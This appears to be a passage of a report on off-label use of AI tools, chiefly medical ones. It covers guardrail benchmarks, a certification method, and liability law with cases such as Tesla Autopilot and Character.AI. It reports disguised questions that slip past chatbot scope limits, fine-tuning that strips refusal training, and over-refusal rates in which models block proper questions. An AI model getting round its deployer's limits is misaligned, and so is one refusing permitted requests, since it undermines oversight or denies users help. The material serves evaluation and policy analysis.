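| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reminder | 56.57 | 100 | 93.81 | 71.44 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |

The reminder greatly improved Llama 3.3's results with almost no loss on proper questions, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of them. In Hindi, a Mistral model given the reminder accepted only 18.57% of proper questions. Asking the model instead to restate the question in its simplest form before answering raised GPT-5's score to 92.17 and harmed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite less. A company therefore has to test any such addition on its own model, in every language its customers use, and with proper questions as well as improper ones.

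One failure can also make others more likely. After the human-resources assistant built on Llama 3.3 answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.60% to 52.99%. Starting a new conversation after a suspicious message might limit this effect, although it would annoy customers whose messages were innocent.

The figure for plain questions matters more for well-meaning users, because few of them disguise their requests, and most of the larger models did well on it. But exam questions are an easy test of whether a model stays within scope. An appointments assistant can recognise a mathematics problem as off-topic far more easily than a patient's remark that the chest pain has got worse, which is partly about the appointment and partly a request for medical advice. Most off-label use of a medical chatbot would resemble the patient's remark.

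Nobody seems to have published OffTopicEval scores for the leading models of late 2026. *ScopeBench* (2026), a newer test of models that carry out tasks on their own, found that eight models kept to their stated scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs.

### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

Tests show only how a guardrail handles the requests somebody has tried. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a guaranteed upper limit on the chance that a chatbot gives a particular off-topic answer, and the limit holds for every possible request.

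Their system uses two models. A capable general model proposes an answer y to the user's prompt x, and L(y|x) is the probability that it writes exactly that answer. A much smaller guide model, trained only on text from the permitted field, then calculates G(y), the probability that it would write the same answer without having seen the prompt. The system releases the answer only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

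Here N is the length of the answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and k sets how strict the check is. If the answer fails, the general model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer. The resulting guarantee is

probability of answer y, whatever the prompt ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof starts with a single try, in which the probability that the system gives answer y is at most L(y|x), the probability that the general model proposes it. The system accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the probability of giving y can't exceed that value either. With T tries, the limit is T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The prompt x doesn't appear in this limit, so rewording the request can't raise it.

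For an answer of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and one try, 2^(kN) is about 10³⁰. If the answer is far from the permitted field, the guide model might give each token a probability of 1 in 1,000. G(y) is then 10⁻⁶⁰, and the chance of that answer is at most about 10⁻³⁰. If the answer belongs to the field, the guide model might give each token a probability of 1 in 10. G(y) is then 10⁻²⁰, and the formula gives a number above 1, so it does not restrict the answer.

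The guarantee covers only individual answers, and there are too many possible off-topic answers to add up their probabilities. In practice, Emde and colleagues calculate the limit for a finite collection of off-topic examples and assume that others are similar. The guide model also does not take the question as input. "Once a year" is a sensible answer about tax returns, so a tax chatbot could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

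The method also depends on the guide model assigning a low probability to forbidden answers. In the medical experiment, the forbidden answers concerned other subjects, such as geography. A guide trained on medical text would probably assign similar probabilities to a diagnosis and to general health information, because both use the same vocabulary. The method can keep a health chatbot from discussing tax, but it probably can't keep it from diagnosing, which is the more important limit for a product like ChatGPT Health.

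The system releases fewer correct answers as the guarantee gets stricter. Without the guarantee, the general model correctly answered 73.4% of questions on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each off-topic example, the system released correct answers to 66.7% of questions. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, this fell to 47.7%. Emde and colleagues calculate that a service with ten requests a second would need a limit of about 1 in a billion to expect one off-topic answer a year. A busy service would therefore lose a substantial share of its correct answers to guard against off-topic requests that the better commercial models already refuse most of the time.

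### What strict limits cost

A guardrail that blocks more improper uses usually blocks more proper ones too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared language models and found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that sounded risky, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. The benchmark tested harmful requests rather than off-label ones, but the bank's topic classifier also let some improper requests through and blocked some proper ones.

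Blocking can also prevent beneficial off-label uses. A hard age limit on Lunit's program would have prevented its use in Freiburg, where it did well on children aged 2 to 14 and where the alternative at night might be a junior doctor alone. In Korea, the program was wrong about one time in four for children aged two or under. A block would also withhold more correct results than wrong ones at that age, but a doctor can't tell which are wrong, and the program makes too many errors to rely on. The evidence supports a firm block for the youngest children and a softer measure for the rest.

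A softer measure could be a warning that the doctor has to acknowledge, with a line to record the reason for going ahead. The red alerts in Penda Health's AI Consult worked in a similar way. The hospital could use the records to see how often staff use the program off-label and, by comparing them with later diagnoses, how well it performs in those cases. Doctors may click through the warning without reading it, for example if it appears for every teenager. A maker could reduce this risk by showing the warning only at ages where tests have found a real drop in performance.

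Some users who are refused will go elsewhere, as participants in the MHRA's workshop feared. A company can count the conversations that end after a refusal, but it can't see what the users do next. The risk depends on the user. A radiologist whose X-ray program rejects a child's film will probably read it without the program, whereas a patient may turn to a general chatbot.

The alternative a user turns to may also be worse than the restricted tool. Saraç and colleagues found that general chatbots read children's heart tracings barely better than chance. A refusal is therefore safer if it directs the user to a reliable source, as in "This program has not been tested on children; ask the on-call radiologist."

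### Models that anyone can download

Most of these guardrails depend on the maker or a hospital running the software. Many developers publish models, including the Llama and Qwen models in OffTopicEval, that anyone can download and run on their own computer. A system prompt, a topic classifier and the guide model that Emde and colleagues use are separate from the downloaded model, so the person running it can leave them out.

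A downloaded model includes its refusal training, but further training can weaken or remove it, and the developer can't see this happen. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't repair or replace the copies already on other people's machines. Tesla, by contrast, could send its recall update to nearly every car with Autopilot.

A downloaded model's lack of built-in limits matters less for off-label use than for deliberate abuse. A hospital that builds a patient assistant on such a model usually wants it to keep to its role, and can add its own instructions, classifier and age checks. This can take little work: a one-sentence reminder raised Llama 3.3 from one of the weaker scores in OffTopicEval to 94.99. But someone at the hospital has to know that the model came without those limits, and test them again whenever the hospital changes the model.

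## Who is liable when off-label use causes harm

Suppose a two-year-old girl arrives at a hospital one night, short of breath. The hospital's network automatically sends her chest X-ray to a program meant for people aged 14 and over. The program reports no finding, although she has a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A junior doctor trusts the result and sends her home, where the lung collapses further and lack of oxygen damages her brain. Her parents could sue the doctor, the hospital, the company that made the program, and a second company that supplied the general image model inside it.

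To win a negligence claim, the parents have to prove that a defendant owed the girl a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. In a product liability claim, they usually have to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury. Off-label use changes the evidence against each defendant, but it doesn't prove any of this by itself.

### The doctor who trusted the result

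A US doctor must use the skill and care of a reasonable doctor in the same field, and the parents normally need an expert witness to explain what such a doctor would have done. A federal statute, 21 U.S.C. 396, protects off-label practice by barring the FDA from using device law to interfere when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device for any condition "within a legitimate health care practitioner-patient relationship". But the statute doesn't restrict malpractice courts, so the doctor could lawfully use the program on a child and still be negligent in relying on it.

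Most US courts treat a product's label as one piece of evidence about careful practice. Minnesota's Supreme Court went further in the drug case *Mulder v. Parke, Davis* (1970). It held that if a maker gives doctors clear instructions and warnings, a doctor who departs from them and harms a patient is presumed negligent and has to justify the departure.

Published tests could provide that justification or undermine it. If the patient were ten, the doctor could cite the good results from Freiburg. If the patient were two, the parents could cite the Korean study in which Lunit's program, at its adult setting, caught only half of the pneumothoraces in the youngest children.

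The parents may not need evidence about the program. If any competent junior doctor would have seen the trapped air on the film, missing it was negligent whatever the program reported. The program matters more if only a specialist would have seen the air, because the question is then whether the doctor should have phoned one.

Under the test from *Bolam* (1957), refined in *Bolitho* (1997), English courts don't find a doctor negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their reasons stand up to logic. Few doctors would defend relying on an adult program for a two-year-old. The MHRA's position that off-label use is at the user's own risk doesn't give the parents a separate claim, but it does make it harder to blame the maker. In an NHS hospital, that risk falls mostly on the trust that employs the doctor, because the trust normally pays the compensation.

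The EU has no common malpractice law. In Germany, a patient normally has to prove that the doctor's error caused the injury, but after a gross error the doctor has to prove that it didn't. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A claim can fail on causation even when the doctor was clearly careless. If prompt treatment would have given the girl a 45% chance of full recovery, and the delay cut it to 20%, an English court would award nothing for the lost chance, because she would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment. Courts in many US states would award her partial compensation.

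### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Juries decide many US malpractice trials, so researchers have tested how people judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked US adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

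| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI finding faced a much higher risk of being held liable than one who had used no AI. Having an AI make the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

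In an earlier experiment on treatment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice got no similar benefit.

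In the girl's case, the doctor and the program both missed the finding, which matches the middle row of the table. But the jurors in these experiments didn't learn that the AI was unsuitable for the patient. The parents' lawyer would tell real jurors this repeatedly, and any protection might disappear. Participants also read short written cases and decided alone, without hearing experts or arguing with other jurors.

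The results suggest that fear of a lawsuit could lead doctors to follow flags they believe are false. This would be particularly wasteful with children, since so many of the program's flags in Freiburg were false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling jurors about the AI's error rate could make them more sympathetic to the radiologist. A hospital that has measured the program's error rate on children could therefore help its doctors defend overruling it.

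### The hospital that forwarded the film

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. But many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the parents may also want to show that the hospital itself was careless in how it chose, installed or supervised the program. They would have a strong case, because the hospital had the manual with the age limit and controlled the network that sent every chest film to the program. The federal protection for off-label practice does little to help the hospital, because it covers a practitioner's decision to use a device, and the network forwarded the film without anyone making that decision.

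A federal anti-discrimination rule also requires US doctors and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, a duty the American Medical Association opposed. The rule covers age as well as race, so it could apply to a program that does much worse on infants. A breach wouldn't automatically prove negligence, but it could support the parents' account of what a careful hospital does.

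British hospitals owe patients a safe system of care as well as competent staff, and the parents could argue that unfiltered films made that system unsafe. Parents in the EU will have a clearer breach to allege once the AI Act's duty to follow a high-risk AI system's instructions takes effect.

If the program did well in a test on the hospital's own child patients, the result would be the hospital's best defence in court. If it did badly and the hospital kept using it, the parents would hardly need other evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the hospital not to test. Courts could remove that incentive by treating the failure to test as careless in itself, at least for a hospital with enough suitable films.

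### The company that made the program

In most US states, parents who claim that a program's design was defective have to describe a reasonable alternative that would have avoided the harm. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to find this difficult with AI products, and to have trouble getting information about how the products work. Describing an alternative is easier in this off-label case because the parents need only propose an age check that reads the patient's file and withholds the result, rather than a better image model.

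Some courts may apply a rule that is much more favorable to makers of prescription devices. Under this rule, a device's design is acceptable if reasonable doctors would use the device for at least one class of patients. A program that works well on adults would meet this standard no matter how badly it worked on babies.

The parents could also claim that the maker failed to warn. The maker would point to the age limit in its manual, and US law usually requires it to warn the doctor, not the patient. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, the surgical-robot case, Washington State's Supreme Court decided in 2017 that the maker also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. The parents' better argument is that the warning was incomplete. A doctor who reads "For patients aged 14 and over" doesn't learn how badly the program did on the youngest children, and a maker that knows this has good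 reason to pass it on.

A maker usually can't escape liability by calling a use "misuse" if it could have foreseen that use. For example, it could easily foresee that a hospital network would forward every chest film to its tool. But a plaintiff in the US may first have to show that the software is a "product". In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk score used in bail decisions wasn't a product under New Jersey's product liability law.

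Federal law can also preempt, or block, a state claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a device that passed the FDA's strictest review is largely immune from state claims that the device should have been safer. That immunity can apply even if the doctor used the device off-label. But most AI devices reach the market through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), passing that review usually does not block state claims, so the maker of the X-ray program would probably have to defend the program's design.

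An Alabama case shows how a maker can win by leaving decisions to doctors. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic to find out whether he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. The clinic licensed a screening program from HeartWise, whose software marked the results of up to 31 tests as normal or abnormal. His report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. He died 17 days after a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him, and an autopsy found an inherited heart disease, according to FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*.

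HeartWise argued that its product was "a screening program, not a diagnostic program" and that doctors used their own judgement. But its brochure claimed that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that Alabama's Supreme Court ruled for the company in 2023 because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors and their clinic, who had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it, but did not decide whether they had been negligent.

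The software applied fixed screening rules and wasn't a modern AI model, but the maker of such a model could raise the same defence. The defence is weaker for the X-ray program, because an age check could have prevented the harm without interfering with anyone's medical judgement.

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers its warnings and what people could reasonably be expected to do with it, including foreseeable off-label use. It is unclear whether the Act covers software that a hospital downloads or uses online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of the Act in 2025.

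### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as an online service. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to an X-ray program that a hospital installed before then, unless a later update changes the program so much that the law treats it as a new product.

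A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the instructions and the reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. The maker could still argue that nobody should expect a program for adults to work on a two-year-old. The parents could answer that people are entitled to expect the program to reject her film.

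The parents would also get help with proof:

- If they have a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results by age. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the parents can succeed by showing that it is likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

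The maker can't use its terms of sale to limit what it owes an injured person. It also can't reduce the child's compensation on the grounds that the hospital was careless too, but it can try to recover part of the money from the hospital. The directive doesn't cover the doctor's own negligence, which falls under national law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Patients generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if their country misses the deadline, they have to rely on its existing law, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state.

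### The company behind the underlying model

The company that supplied the general image model has the best chance of avoiding liability. Under the usual US rule, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and that integration made the product defective. A model that describes images accurately enough for most purposes may not be defective just because another company built an unreliable X-ray program with it. The program's maker chose the medical task, tested the program and set the age limit.

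The parents' case would be stronger if the supplier had helped adapt the model to chest X-rays, or had changed it without telling the program's maker. British and EU law also allow claims against the maker of a defective component. The new directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model wouldn't be liable under it, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product would be.

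### Benavides and the road Autopilot was not designed for

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

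As in the 2016 crash in Florida, the driver, McGee, was using Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla should have prevented that use and had oversold the system. Tesla blamed McGee, who also had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the blame on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

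Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups want that court to reject any duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because a company can be responsible for the smaller share of a harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

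The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages but only about 1.6 times the implied total of roughly $129 million, so whether it exceeds that limit depends on which figure counts as the compensation. A Florida bill to restrict such claims against makers of driver-assistance systems stalled in March 2026.

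The verdict shows that a jury can hold a maker partly responsible even when the user was obviously careless and the maker had given instructions. It doesn't establish that a maker must always block off-label use, and it doesn't bind juries in other cases. The appeals court could set a rule for future cases or decide the appeal on narrower grounds. If EU product liability law had applied and the car had been defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him.

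### Chatbots used for emotional support

Lawsuits over chatbots that people confide in raise a similar question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 sued the company behind Character.AI, where he had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot character. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Her claims included defective design and failure to warn.

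In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design flaws, such as the lack of age checks, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

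*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, is more directly about off-label use. The parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unintended use" of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred use for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

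Those are OpenAI's arguments, not a court's findings. Banning a use in the terms doesn't make it unforeseeable, which is a problem for the first argument. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate came after the boy's death, so the family would still have to show what the company knew or should have known earlier.

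Causation is probably the harder issue in such cases. A court has to decide whether a different design would have changed what a distressed person did, when family, illness and events at school may all have contributed. The conversation records help because they show what the chatbot wrote and when. The parents of the girl with the pneumothorax might have no record of whether the doctor looked at the program's result.

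### Who should bear the risk

In autumn 2026, American doctors tried to move more of the risk to technology companies. A framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) gives doctors, developers and health-care organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also targets indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's legal costs or the reverse (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

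In November the association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Organisations that require doctors to use a product should, in its view, be held responsible for the product's errors. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance, because the systems are hard to inspect from outside. Vaidya reports that provider groups argued in comments to the FDA that makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

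The doctors' proposed shield would not cover most off-label use, because it depends on doctors using the product as intended. It would not protect the doctor who relied on an adult program for a two-year-old. The proposal on compulsory use might help that doctor if the hospital had required doctors to use the program.

Developers mainly answer that they give instructions and that users control what happens next, as HeartWise, Tesla and OpenAI each argued in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. This is reasonable if the reviewer can recognise an error, but much less reasonable when the user is a patient alone with a chatbot, or a junior doctor using the program because no specialist is available.

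A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) is one way to test both positions. A precaution is worth taking if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it prevents (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Economists add that the law should usually put the burden on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Suppose 100 hospitals each send 200 films of children under two through an adult program every year. One film in 10,000 leads to a serious injury that would not otherwise have happened, and each injury costs $1 million. The expected harm is two injuries, or $2 million a year. With invented but plausible costs, the options might look like this:

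| Precaution | Cost per year (B) | Harm prevented per year (P × L) |
|---|---|---|
| The maker adds an age check | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Every hospital filters its own films | $1.5 million | $1.8 million |
| Every hospital trains its doctors on the age limit | $1 million | $0.5 million |

The maker is clearly the least-cost avoider because it can build the check once, while 100 hospitals would each need to build a filter. If the maker does nothing, each hospital should still filter its films, because that costs $15,000 and prevents $18,000 of harm. Once the maker has added its check, only $200,000 of harm remains across all the hospitals, which is less than the filters would cost. Training is the worst option because written limits seem to change behaviour so little.

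The burden of the age check should also include any correct findings that doctors lose when the program rejects a film. Those losses matter less for children under two, but for a 12-year-old they could easily make the burden of a complete block greater than the harm it prevents.

The answer changes if the hospital departs from the intended task or setting. Suppose a hospital has nobody to read the 500 night scans a year that its stroke software doesn't flag. If one in 5,000 leads to a $1 million injury, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A remote specialist could read them for $60 each, or $30,000 a year. The maker can't see the hospital's rota, and another warning would probably achieve little, so the hospital should pay for the harm.

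The provider groups are therefore right about limits that software can check, and developers are right about decisions that only the user can see. With health chatbots, the company is usually better placed than the patient to prevent harm, because it can test the product on thousands of people and change it for everyone. That doesn't mean it should pay for every bad outcome, since a chatbot that wrongly sends one person home may send many others to hospital in time.

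Since January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

### Whether liability changes behaviour

These calculations influence companies and hospitals only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages.

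Liability can also lead doctors to provide more care without helping patients. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue. Those patients received about 5% less intensive inpatient care than if they had been able to sue, with no measurable harm to their health. A doctor worried about liability for overruling an AI tool might similarly order a scan every time it flags a problem, even when the flag is likely false.

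In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) examined research on cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine, and found no good evidence that lawsuits had made them safer. They argued that regulation and makers' concern for their reputation already create much of the pressure to make widely sold products safe. That argument is weaker for an AI program whose off-label errors nobody counts, because neither regulators nor customers would hear about them.

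Making suppliers liable can also discourage useful products. After lawsuits over jaw implants in the early 1990s, some large chemical companies stopped selling materials to implant makers because the small sales weren't worth the legal risk. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that new implant inventions fell sharply afterwards. If courts made suppliers of general-purpose models liable for harm from every medical product built on them, some suppliers might forbid medical use. Small companies that make medical tools for children could be among the first to lose access.

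Few injured patients sue. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) studied New York hospital records from 1984 and identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After adjusting for how they had sampled the records, they estimated the share who had filed at about 1.5%. If 2% of families in the X-ray example won full compensation, the maker would expect to pay $36,000 a year for harm that a $200,000 age check could prevent. The check would save the maker money only if at least one family in nine won full compensation. Parents of a severely injured child are more likely to sue than most patients, but they may not know that AI was involved.

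In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) found only 51 US court cases in which software was connected with a physical injury, and many of those didn't involve AI. With so few decisions, a hospital's lawyer can't predict how a court would treat off-label use. Mello, quoted by Medical Brief, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues, but they can only do so if cases reach them and don't settle first.

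Contracts can also move the cost away from the party best able to prevent the harm. If a hospital has agreed to cover the program maker's losses, the maker has little financial reason to add an age check, even if a court finds its design defective. Hospitals can ask the maker to cover their losses instead, but AI vendors may resist a broad promise to do so, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. The EU directive protects injured patients from such terms, but it doesn't stop businesses from dividing the cost between themselves.

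A hospital with enough bargaining power could write the least-cost-avoider argument into its contract. The maker would pay for harm that a check in the software could have prevented, and the hospital would pay for harm from its own staffing or choice of task. Both would need a record of each patient's age, the program's version and output, and what the doctor saw. An injured child's parents would need the same record to bring a claim.
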